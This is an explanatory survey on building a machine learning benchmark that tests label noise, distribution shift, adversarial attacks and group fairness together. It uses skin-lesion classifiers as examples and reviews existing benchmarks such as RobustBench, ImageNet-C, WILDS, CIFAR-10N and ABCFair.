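# Building a machine learning benchmark that tests noise, distribution shift, adversaries and fairness together

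## Reliability, its threats and how a benchmark measures them

A machine learning classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort inputs into classes. People label each training example with its correct class, and the program adjusts itself until its predictions mostly match the labels. Developers usually report the classifier's clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on unaltered, in-distribution test data (data from the same population as the training data). A benchmark is a shared test with fixed data and fixed scoring that lets developers compare their models.

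Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, define reliability as whether a system can be counted on to do its job for a given time under specified conditions, and whether evidence supports this. For AI agents, they extend the job to include memory, tool use and permissions. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability but does not establish reliability, because it covers only the conditions in the test data. A threat to reliability is anything that can make a deployed model fail even though it did well on ordinary test data. The main threats are noise, distribution shift and adversaries.

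### One kind of classifier, four failures

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) built a fairly typical skin-lesion classifier as the baseline for their own method. They took an image network already trained on everyday photographs and tuned it to separate melanoma, the skin cancer most likely to kill, from other lesions. Their images came from HAM10000, a public archive of 10,015 pictures that clinicians in Austria and Australia took through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. The baseline correctly classified 84.8% of 342 held-out images from the same archive, half of them melanomas.

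A classifier like this may have learned from wrong labels. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) reports label errors in 32% of Fitzpatrick17k, another public skin collection, which has 16,577 photographs. The medically screened crowd workers who checked the collection agreed less about labels than about other defects such as duplicates, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is too large to ignore.

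A model may also move to a hospital with different cameras and patients. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* that skin-image collections differ by institution, by camera and by how common each disease is. They report that the best algorithm in a 2019 competition fell from 82.0% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on each class) on familiar data to 58.8% on a collection meant to reflect the variety of clinical practice. Diseases missing from the training data were especially hard to classify.

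Images can also be altered deliberately to make a model fail. Attia and Mukherjee changed every pixel of their test images slightly in the direction that raises the model's error, and the baseline's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 8.5%. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues had already shown this weakness in 2018 in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, where changes that no human could see reduced a melanoma classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 0%. They also suggested a motive. An insurer might pay for skin surgery only if an algorithm confirms the need for it, so a dishonest dermatologist could alter the images to get paid.

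Finally, a model can serve some patients worse than others. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* reports results for OpenAI's general-purpose model on 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin-tone classes. From dermatoscope images alone, the model detected 40 of 48 melanomas (83%) in one class and 18 of 48 (38%) in another.

These failures are easy to confuse. Attia and Mukherjee also tested their baseline on 100 images of dark skin from outside HAM10000, and it scored 64.0%. The images came from other clinics, so the drop can't be attributed to skin tone alone. A statistical filter marked 37 of the images as unlike the training data, and accuracy on the remaining 63 was 81.0%. The model therefore got only about 13 of the 37 unfamiliar images right, or 35%. Attia and Mukherjee argue that it is unfair to penalise a model for data so different from its training data.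 That may be fair when judging the training method, but it is a poor rule for a benchmark. HAM10000 is mostly light skin, so dark skin may be part of what made those images unfamiliar, and dropping them would hide failures that affect dark-skinned patients.

### From one loss to four definitions

Write $h$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The 0–1 loss $\ell(h(x),y)$ is 1 when the model gets an example wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Its average over a population $P$ is the risk:

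$$R_P(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples drawn from $P$, so a risk of 0.152 is a clean accuracy of 84.8%. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, writes risk this way, always with the data source in the subscript. This notation is useful for designing a benchmark because each threat changes an identifiable part of the expression.

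Noise means random errors in labels or inputs that nobody chose in order to cause a failure. For label noise the simplest measure is the flip rate $\eta=\Pr(\tilde{y}\neq y)$, where $\tilde{y}$ is the label on record. Flipped labels in the training data produce a different model, usually a worse one. Flipped labels in the test data spoil the measurement instead, and Diochnos therefore keeps the word "risk" for trustworthy labels and speaks of a disagreement rate where the labels may be faulty. With two classes and purely random flips, a model appears wrong either when it errs on an unflipped example or when it is right on a flipped one:

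$$\text{disagreement}=(1-\eta)R+\eta(1-R)=\eta+(1-2\eta)R$$

A model with a true error of 15.2% would have a measured error of about 22.2% on a test set with a tenth of its labels flipped, and a perfect model would have a measured error of 10%. In expectation, the ranking of models stays the same as long as $\eta$ is below one half. The ranking can change if the wrong labels cluster in the difficult diagnoses, as they may well do in dermatology.

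Noise in a test input, such as blur, static or typing errors, is called corruption. Benchmarks usually apply it at several levels of severity.

Distribution shift is a difference between the population $P$ behind the training data and the population $Q$ in which people use the model. The loss on $Q$ is $R_Q(h)$, and the damage is $R_Q(h)-R_P(h)$. $Q$ can differ from $P$ in several ways at once. *BenchMD* (2023) lists the differences between three public skin-image collections. One comes from Spain, one from Austria and Australia, and one from Brazil. Two contain dermatoscope images and the third contains smartphone pictures. The category "other diseases" also covers different conditions in different collections. Any one of these differences may be enough to cause a shift. Chamarthi (2023), in *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification*, notes that a new imaging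 system, or a part of the body absent from the training data, can do so by itself.

An adversary is someone who chooses inputs or training data in order to make the model fail. A threat model states what the adversary knows, may change and wants. Knowledge matters a lot: Finlayson and colleagues reached 0% by computing the alterations on the melanoma classifier itself, and 37.9% by computing them on a separately trained model of the same design. For attacks on inputs, let $U(x)$ be the perturbation set, everything into which the adversary may turn $x$. Often it contains all images whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by no more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The loss is then a worst case for each example, averaged over examples:

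$$R_{\text{adv}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell(h(x'),y)\Big]$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes this quantity as the chance of a mistake on a random test example or on any allowed perturbation of it. Robust accuracy is one minus this figure. The formula keeps the original label $y$, which makes sense only if the perturbation doesn't change the correct label. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) defines other versions, including one for adversaries who gain from errors in only one direction, as the dishonest dermatologist would.

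Experimenters cannot check every member of $U(x)$, so they run an attack, which searches for a member that the model gets wrong. The accuracy they report is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the results of Attia and Mukherjee show how loose that bound can be. Their baseline scored 8.5% at a budget of 0.01 and 50.0% at a budget of 0.10. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger set contains the smaller, so their one-step attack must have missed damaging alterations at the larger budget.

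Replacing the maximum with a random draw from $U(x)$ gives a corruption test. A model can remain accurate under nearly every small change to an image and still fail on the one an adversary would pick. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) treats average-case and worst-case performance as two goals to balance, and *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness to random noise and to adversarial changes separately for the same classifier.

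In its simplest form, group fairness concerns the group gap, which is the difference in a chosen error or decision rate between groups of people. For plain error, the gap between groups $a$ and $b$ is $R_P(h\mid a)-R_P(h\mid b)$. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

### Loss under a condition

All of this fits into one expression. A condition $c$ is one complete test setting: a level of noise, a shift and an attack, any of which may be absent. It fixes the training data $T$, the test population $Q$ and the perturbation set $U(x)$, and the loss under it is

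$$L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\Big[\max_{x'\in U(x)}\ell\big(h_T(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

where $h_T$ is the model that results from training on $T$.

| Condition | Training data $T$ | Test data $Q$ | Adversary's options $U(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | from $P$ | from $P$ | $x$ alone |
| Label noise | from $P$, with labels flipped at rate $\eta$ | from $P$ | $x$ alone |
| Corruption | from $P$ | from $P$, with random damage to the inputs | $x$ alone |
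| Distribution shift | from $P$ | from another population | $x$ alone |
| Attack on inputs | from $P$ | from $P$ | everything within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ |

Fairness has no row in this table because computing a group gap does not change the data. The evaluator splits the results under a condition $c$ by group and compares $L_a(c)$ with $L_b(c)$, which is possible for every row. The evaluator reports an average for noise and shift and a worst case for attacks, and can compare either between groups. A benchmark that treats fairness as a fourth disturbance, rather than a way of reading results, will tend to measure it once, on clean data, and miss a gap that appears only when the pictures are blurred.

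*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Tan and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) similarly examines whether accepted practices for building fair software still hold under faulty labels, missing data or shift. Its testing tool alters a whole dataset much as an image test alters a picture. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025) goes further by treating fairness, robustness and generalization as different views of shared distributional problems. In its experiments, problems that its theory classed as equivalent differed by less than 3% in worst-group accuracy. This view has some merit, because a group's loss is a loss under shift when $Q$ is restricted to that group's patients. An evaluator still needs to compare groups under every condition and choose carefully which rate to compare. In the GPT-5.2 results, for example, the class with the best melanoma detection (83%) had 48% of its harmless lesions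 correctly cleared, while a class with 40% detection had 68%.

The threats also occur at different stages. Label noise affects training, corruption and shift affect the model in use, and an adversary can act at either stage, by poisoning the training data or by altering inputs later. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the later attack requires only the ability to submit a picture, not access to the training process or the hospital's computers. A benchmark that accepts only finished models therefore cannot test poisoning or label noise in training. To test them, it has to accept training procedures and run them on damaged data.

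### Where noise ends and shift begins

In the table, corruption and distribution shift both alter only $Q$. Formally, every corruption is a shift, since a population of blurred images differs from a population of sharp ones, so researchers classify the same blurred image differently. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, cite work on image corruptions under robustness to distribution shift. *MorphGen* (2025) applies artificial corruptions to images of tissue slides as stand-ins for real artifacts and differences between scanners. But Gröger and colleagues count severely blurred images as a defect in the data. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* separates the two causes. The classifier did badly on pictures from an internet forum because of poor image quality (43.2% accuracy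 on adequate pictures, 32.9% on inadequate ones), and badly on a telemedicine collection because of disorders it had not been trained on.

The boundary between noise and adversaries is also unclear. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) lists deliberate attacks under "corruption", and learning theorists call errors chosen by an adversary "malicious noise".

A combined benchmark needs one convention for classifying these threats, and their origin is the most workable basis. A change that someone chose in order to cause a failure is adversarial, however small or noise-like it looks. Random damage to an input from the original population is noise. Data from a different population or set-up are a shift, including any blur the new camera introduces. This convention is practical because software can add blur to an existing picture, which lets the evaluator compare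 the same lesion before and after, whereas a picture from a new hospital has no undamaged version to compare it with. Under this convention, good accuracy on artificially blurred slides is evidence about blur, but a claim about new scanners requires images from new scanners.

### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark has a task, data, conditions, a metric, rules and usually a leaderboard. *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection* describes a small 2016 challenge that illustrates each part. The task was to classify a lesion as benign or malignant. The data were 900 labelled training images and 379 test images from one public archive, so the challenge tested only one condition, clean data. The metric mattered because only 75 of the test images showed melanomas, and a program that always answered "benign" would have scored 80% accuracy. The rules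 created two contests, one in which entrants also received an outline of each lesion and one in which they had to find the outline themselves. The leaderboards ranked 18 and 25 participants.

A general benchmark would differ mainly in its conditions. It would vary noise, shift and attack while holding the task, model and metric fixed, report every result by group, and repeat this on more than one task. Corso and colleagues did part of this. They scored models on clean accuracy, shift, attack and two properties related to how well a model estimates its own uncertainty, then averaged the five into a single aggregate score. They left out label noise and fairness.

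Varying the threats together also lets an evaluator measure interaction, which is the part of two threats' combined damage that their separate effects do not predict. The formula allows this, since $Q$ can differ from $P$ while $U(x)$ contains more than $x$, and Balcan and colleagues analyse that case in theory. The obstacle is the number of combinations. Four noise levels, four populations and four attack budgets, each set including "none", already make 64 conditions, and five skin-tone classes turn those into 320 group results for a single model on a single task.

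## What existing single-threat benchmarks measure and miss

Researchers have built good benchmarks for attacks, corruption, distribution shift, wrong labels and fairness, but these mostly test one problem at a time, each with its own data and rules. Designers of a combined benchmark can borrow a lot from them, but can't simply add up their scores.

### Attacks within a fixed budget

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the main public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist attack. It uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which hold tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The adversary knows the model completely and may alter each test picture within a fixed limit. The ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") rule caps the change to any colour value at 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ℓ2 rule, used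 only for CIFAR, caps the square root of the summed squared changes at 0.5. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks, and lists clean accuracy beside robust accuracy.

A robust accuracy figure means little without its budget, because the two budgets allow different attacks. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, more than three times what the ℓ2 budget allows. But the ℓ2 budget allows an adversary to change a single value by half the brightness range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

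Croce and colleagues exclude models that behave randomly, models that solve an optimization problem for every prediction, and models whose output does not change smoothly enough with the input to guide an attack. Such designs often make the standard attack fail without making the model any safer. Excluding them makes the scores more trustworthy, but it also means the benchmark does not evaluate those designs. The organisers also rerun the attack, post a lower score when an outsider finds a stronger one, and publish many of the models for anyone to download. A combined benchmark should adopt these three practices.

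The current scores come from Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who took all 186 attack-resistant models from the four leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Clean accuracy of the top model | Robust accuracy of the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
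| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The best robust accuracy on the first of these leaderboards was 66.56% in 2021. It rose by almost nine points over the next three years and has not changed since. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, and MeanSparse, a method from that year, leads all four leaderboards.

Bunzel focuses mainly on how much clean accuracy robust models lose, which the RobustBench leaderboard does not show. It lists each robust model's clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model would have scored. On ImageNet, where Bunzel could match every model to the published accuracy of its architecture, the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average. The CIFAR-100 figure, 17.5 points, is probably too high because Bunzel often had to substitute a similar architecture. For the top CIFAR-100 model, the substitute's accuracy is 95.34%, the same number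 he uses for that network on the much easier CIFAR-10. With exact matches alone, the loss is 14.0 points, which is still large.

RobustBench has other limitations. Each leaderboard tests a single perturbation budget, usually the one the developers trained for, so a model could lose most of its accuracy under slightly larger perturbations and keep its rank. The adversary can alter test images but cannot poison the training data. CIFAR-10's ten classes are all animals and vehicles, so any fairness analysis would have to compare those classes rather than groups of people.

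### Corruptions that stop being new

ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C test models on accidental image damage rather than adversarial attacks. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) corrupted ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways, including static, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. They applied all 75 combinations and made smaller versions for CIFAR-10 and other datasets. Every model is tested on the same corrupted images and labels. Developers may train on other distortions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it.

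Their score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an early image network, because some corruptions are harder than others. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage, is the mCE. AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7. That looks like progress in robustness, but ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures (23.9% against 43.5%), so corruption has eaten up much of its lead. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which subtracts each model's clean error first. By that measure robustness got slightly worse between AlexNet and the ResNets.

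CIFAR-10-C has little room left for improvement. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% average accuracy on its 15 corruptions in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, by training on computer-generated pictures and on pictures repainted in the style of artworks. The same model scored only 3.5 points higher on clean pictures, at 97.01%. The previous leader on RobustBench's separate leaderboard for corruptions scored 92.78%. The lead is small and slightly overstated, because Siedel and colleagues report the best of three training runs. On CIFAR-100-C, their best model scored 74.9%.

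ImageNet-C, a corruption test, was supposed to show how a model copes with image damage absent from its training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that collections scraped from the web already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, so a model trained on them may do well because its training data included similar damage. In the paper's tests of 58 models on a simplified ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes, average accuracy stayed near or above 60% even as the damage got worse.

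ImageNet-C is not solved. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model trained on web pictures and their captions, averages 25.7% accuracy on it, with 13.0% under Gaussian noise and 55.0% under changed brightness. Sixteen broad classes are much easier to tell apart than a thousand narrow ones, which may explain a good part of the difference. Developers still use the test to compare new models. *DINOv3* (2025), for instance, reports the best robustness on it among the models it compares. But a good score is now weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar damage.

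Li and colleagues built six stranger distortions to restore that inference, including covering pictures in stickers and rebuilding them as mosaics of other pictures. One large model that classified 99.8% of undamaged pictures correctly got 24.6% with stickers, and 67.4% after training on the same distortions. The distorted pictures therefore still contain usable information, but the new test will become less informative, as the old one did, if developers train on it. Whether a corruption is new depends partly on what the model has trained on, so without a record of each model's training data, benchmark users can't distinguish robustness from practice on the same distortions.

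### Shift between real populations

ImageNet-C always uses the same set of photographs, whereas *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) changes the population the data come from. It assembles ten datasets in which each example belongs to a "domain", such as a hospital, wildlife camera, region or product reviewer. In some datasets the test domains are new. In others they all appear in the training data, but some are rare, and the score is the accuracy on the worst domain. WILDS fixes the data, the division into training and test domains, and a metric for each dataset, while developers vary how they train. Version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight datasets without changing the labelled data or metrics, so earlier results remain comparable.

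A run on Camelyon17, one of the ten, shows how far a model's score can fall at new hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch of a lymph-node slide contains tumour. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained a standard network on patches from three hospitals, following the WILDS recipe. The network scored 96.6% on new patches from those hospitals, then 78.7% and 67.3% at two hospitals it had not seen. In the notation of the previous section, $R_Q(h)-R_P(h)$ is 0.18 for the first unseen hospital and 0.29 for the second. Two hospitals are weak evidence for a claim about hospitals in general, particularly when their scores differ by 11 points.

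It is also unclear from the results what caused the drop, since staining, scanners and patients may all differ between hospitals. Koh and colleagues also deliberately chose shifts that hurt performance and left out several that didn't, including one in a police dataset on weapon possession across race and location. That makes sense for a benchmark meant to stimulate better methods, but it means the average drop on WILDS estimates how much performance falls when a shift is harmful, and is of little use for estimating how often real shifts are harmful.

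WILDS comes closest of these threat benchmarks to measuring gaps between groups. Its CivilComments dataset has 448,000 online comments that a model sorts into toxic and harmless. The dataset treats demographic groups as domains and scores the model on the group where it does worst. On FMoW, a dataset of satellite pictures, Koh and colleagues report that a model correctly identified land use in 55.3% of pictures from the Americas and 32.8% from Africa. Papers commonly report FMoW results as average accuracy on familiar data and worst-region accuracy on shifted data, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) does. The difference between those numbers combines the effect of time with the gap between regions, and a reader can't separate them.

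Three benchmarks for data in tables, such as medical or financial records, each isolate a different failure. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt released TableShift, the tabular counterpart of WILDS, in 2023 with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In *Table2Image*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe it as a test of natural differences between training and deployment populations, and compare it with two more specialised benchmarks. TabFSBench tests changes in the columns and relates the loss of accuracy to how important the changed columns were. TabularBench tests combinations of models and defences against attacks that must respect the constraints of the data.

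### Wrong labels in the training data

Label noise needs a different kind of benchmark because it corrupts the data before training. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which Wei and colleagues released in 2022, contain the original CIFAR training images with new labels from paid online workers. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. Taking one worker's label per image gives about 17 or 18% wrong labels, and a majority vote cuts this to about 9%. A deliberately noisier version uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, which makes about 40% of its labels wrong. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per image, and about 40% of these are also wrong. Researchers apply different training methods to the same images and noisy labels, then compare accuracy on a fixed, clean test set.

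These labels are useful because they contain mistakes people really made. Many experiments use artificial flips instead. Lee and colleagues, for example, replaced 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training labels in their tables with a random other class. Artificial flips let an experimenter set the rate exactly and repeat the draw, but they make every confusion equally likely, whereas people confuse cats with dogs far more often than with lorries. The training methods that work best with random flips may not work best with such clustered mistakes.

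Because CIFAR-10N's labels are fixed, it can't measure how much a model's predictions change when different labels are wrong. Lee and colleagues measured this by training models on different random draws of label noise at the same rate and comparing the predictions for each test example. They scored instability as 1 if the predicted class changed, and otherwise as half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities. Models with good accuracy under noise did not necessarily give stable predictions. Two equally accurate models may therefore make different decisions about the same patient or loan applicant only because different training labels were wrong.

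More recent work uses data whose true labels are uncertain. CleanPatrick, a 2025 skin-image benchmark from Gröger and colleagues, scores methods for finding faulty images and labels, so it tests dataset cleaning rather than a classifier's ability to learn despite the faults. Neither CleanPatrick nor CIFAR-10N tests what should worry a fairness evaluator most, which is wrong labels being more common for one group than for another. CIFAR-10N cannot test this because its images contain no demographic groups.

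### Group gaps in tables

Fairness researchers mostly work with tabular data about people, and their benchmarks compare methods for reducing gaps between groups. The Fair Fairness Benchmark covers six methods that change how a model trains, with particular emphasis on whether training is stable. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten methods, of which some alter the data before training, some alter the training itself, and one alters the finished model's decisions. It uses five prediction tasks from American census surveys, with between 620,937 and 3.2 million records each, and a dataset of 856 school pupils. The protected attributes include sex, age, race and disability.

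ABCFair measures a gap in relative terms. It takes a rate, such as the share of people who get a positive decision, computes it for each group, and reports the largest relative departure from the overall rate:

$$\max_{q}\left|\frac{\gamma(q)}{\bar{\gamma}}-1\right|$$

Here $\gamma(q)$ is the rate in group $q$ and $\bar{\gamma}$ is the rate for everyone. If a bank approves 40% of all applicants and 30% of one group, that group's departure is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the bank approves 4% of all applicants and 3% of the group, although the difference is then one percentage point instead of ten.

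There is no top score to quote. Defrance and colleagues argue that searching for the best method per dataset has limited value because methods solve different problems. A method designed to equalise approval rates tends to score well on that measure but may score poorly on another. Results also depend on how the evaluator forms the groups. A model can treat women and Black people acceptably on average but still treat Black women badly, and an evaluator who examines sex and race separately will miss this. Examining the two attributes together reveals the problem but leaves fewer people in each group, so the estimates become less certain. ABCFair handles several attributes at once, but the Fair Fairness Benchmark does not.

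The school dataset is the most interesting part for a combined benchmark because it in effect tests label noise and fairness together. Its training labels are people's guesses about how pupils would do, and its test labels are the pupils' actual results. Defrance and colleagues regard the guesses as much more biased than the results, though the results are probably biased too. The label errors may depend on the group, a case CIFAR-10N can't cover. The dataset is tiny, and Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that such double-labelled datasets are rare and often small.

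Neither fairness benchmark includes an attack or a change of population. Tan and Tizpaz-Niari's 2026 study comes closer by examining fairness practices under faulty or shifted data, but it tests advice to developers and does not maintain a shared leaderboard.

### Why the scores cannot be put side by side

Published results can't be averaged into a meaningful combined score if they come from different models. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 75.28%, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C is 93.54%, and accuracy on the worse of the two new hospitals in Camelyon17 is 67.3%. These average 78.7%, but the first result belongs to a very large network trained to resist attack, the second to a much smaller one trained on artificial and repainted pictures, and the third to a standard network trained on tissue slides. The results don't show whether the attack-resistant network would handle snow, or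 how either CIFAR network would perform on hospital slides.

The training rules differ as well. RobustBench expects developers to train against the type of attack it tests, whereas ImageNet-C discourages training on its test corruptions. About a quarter of the models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard used additional training data. WILDS supplies the domain of each training example and, for Camelyon17, validation data from a hospital that is not in the training set. A developer who chooses settings using that hospital's results has an advantage over one who uses only results from the training hospitals, as in the 2026 run.

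Two papers can both report iWildCam scores that should not be compared. For example, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses the official WILDS split of iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera pictures, but a lighter set-up than the official high-resolution one. The paper sensibly presents its results as a comparison among its own models and warns against reading them as leaderboard results.

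The benchmarks also use different metrics. On ImageNet-C alone, Hendrycks and Dietterich report mean corruption error (mCE), which is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, while RobustBench reports plain average accuracy. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) subtracts the mCE from one, which turns ResNet-50's 76.7 into 23.3%. The wildlife-camera task uses macro F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications for each species and then gives rare and common species equal weight. A relative group gap of 0.25 doesn't fit any of these scales. Rescaling every metric to run from 0 to 100 wouldn't make the scores comparable, because they would still measure different things.

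Tang and colleagues removed some of these obstacles. They trained 49 image architectures with matched settings and tested them all on ImageNet against attacks, corruptions and small differences in how software decodes and resizes a picture. Holding the data and training constant makes a difference between two architectures much easier to interpret. Lee and colleagues did something similar for tabular data, using a common protocol to test the effects of irrelevant columns, wrong labels and "shortcuts". A shortcut is an artificial column that predicts the answer during training but becomes useless at test time. They give the same reason for their approach: separate studies of reliability are hard to compare because their datasets, disturbances and protocols differ.

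Neither project reports results for groups of people, and the obstacle is the data. The image benchmarks have widely accepted attack budgets but mostly lack demographic labels. The fairness tables have those labels, but there is no agreed set of allowed attacks for them. A limit of 8/255 makes sense for brightness but not for marital status. An applicant could perhaps misstate weekly working hours, but a change to hours may also have to be consistent with a change to income, and it is not obvious whether an adversary should be able to change age at all. TabularBench's constrained attacks begin to address this problem, although each new table needs its own constraints.

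### Coverage of the four dimensions

The table below shows what each benchmark routinely tests, not what its data might permit. It also includes the study by Corso and colleagues from the previous section. "Groups" means results for groups of people or, where noted, for world regions. A row with two filled cells usually means two separate tests. OODRobustBench, which tests attacks on shifted images, is one of the few projects that apply two threats to the same input.

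| Benchmark | Noise | Distribution shift | Adversaries | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | Corruptions, on a separate leaderboard | No | ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks | No |
| ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C | 15 corruptions at five severities | No | No | No |
| WILDS | No | Ten datasets with natural shifts | No | Demographic groups in CivilComments, regions in FMoW |
| TableShift | No | Natural shifts in tables | No | Not as a standard result |
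| TabFSBench | No | Changed columns | No | No |
| TabularBench | No | No | Attacks that respect the data's constraints | No |
| CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N | Human errors in training labels | No | No | No |
| ABCFair | Biased training labels in one small dataset | No | No | Seven fairness measures, several attributes |
| Fair Fairness Benchmark | No | No | No | Six fairness measures, one attribute at a time |
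| Tang and colleagues | Corruptions and software differences | No | Several attacks at three budgets | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Wrong training labels and irrelevant columns | An artificial shortcut that disappears | No | No |
| Corso and colleagues | No label noise | Yes | Yes | No |

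## Whether a good result on one threat predicts the others

The empty cells in that table would matter little if a model's score on one threat predicted its scores on the others, because a developer could run the easiest test and infer the rest. Researchers who scored many models on several properties mostly found weak relations between the scores, while researchers who compared accuracy on familiar and shifted data often found a strong, regular relation. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in how they defined their scores.

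### Five scores for 500 models

Corso and colleagues took 234 models published with WILDS and trained 287 more. The models covered three WILDS tasks, iWildCam (182 species), FMoW (62 kinds of land use) and Camelyon17. Each model received five scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The score $p_{\text{ID}}$ is clean accuracy.

| Score | Definition | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean performance | $p_{\text{ID}}$ | 1,024 familiar pictures |
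| Shift robustness | Average of $p_i/p_{\text{ID}}$ over three shifts | Two natural shifts and one mild artificial corruption |
| Adversarial robustness | $p_{\text{adv}}/p_{\text{ID}}$ | 128 pictures under AutoAttack, ℓ∞ budget 3/255 |
| Calibration | 1 minus the average calibration error divided by 0.5 | Familiar data and the three shifts |
| Outlier detection | Average success of four detection methods | Pictures from other tasks, and pure static |

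Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 80% confident should be right 80% of the time. The detection methods are meant to flag pictures unrelated to the task. For Camelyon17, where every model did well, Corso and colleagues rescaled the clean score so that 70% accuracy counted as 0.

They sorted the models into seven groups by training method, subtracted each group's average from its scores, and computed $R^2$ for every pair of scores. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in one score explained by a straight-line fit on the other. Most values were below 0.2. Only shift robustness and calibration were related on all three tasks, most strongly among models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks. Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness had a weak negative relation.

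It is easy to read too much into these low values. A model that falls from 80% to 64% under shift and one that falls from 50% to 40% both score 0.8 for shift robustness. If every model kept exactly four fifths of its accuracy, clean accuracy would predict shifted accuracy perfectly but would have no correlation with this score. Subtracting the group averages also removes the differences between training methods, which matter to a developer choosing one. With 128 attacked pictures, a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 4.4 points, and this noise weakens any correlation that exists. Corso and colleagues established that the share of accuracy a model keeps under one threat is a poor predictor of its other scores, at least among models trained in similar ways.

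Their comparison of training methods is easier to use. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, was the only method that consistently raised adversarial robustness. It did little on Camelyon17, where robustness was already fairly high. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of up to five models, improved nearly everything except outlier detection. Averaged across the tasks, the best ensemble's aggregate score was about 0.12 higher than the best baseline's. The average gain from fine-tuning large pretrained models was about 0.08, but this can hide a sharp loss of adversarial robustness on Camelyon17.

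### Adding fairness to the comparison

*An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Singh, Varshney and colleagues, 2021) included fairness, which Corso and colleagues did not. Singh's team trained four common types of model on eight tables of personal data, on subjects such as mortgages, poverty and heart disease. For seven of the tables, they held back test data with a different distribution from the training data. For example, they trained on urban Mexican households and tested on rural ones, or trained on people in Kenya, Rwanda and Tanzania and tested on people in Uganda.

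Their fairness measure was disparate impact, the rate of favourable decisions in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group. A value of 1 means equal rates. They measured adversarial robustness as the average amount an attacker had to change a record to flip the decision.

No type of model did well on everything. Gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, was the most accurate on seven of the eight tables and lost relatively little accuracy under shift. Gradient boosting and random forests (large collections of independently trained trees) were the hardest to attack on familiar data, but they lost much of that resistance under shift.

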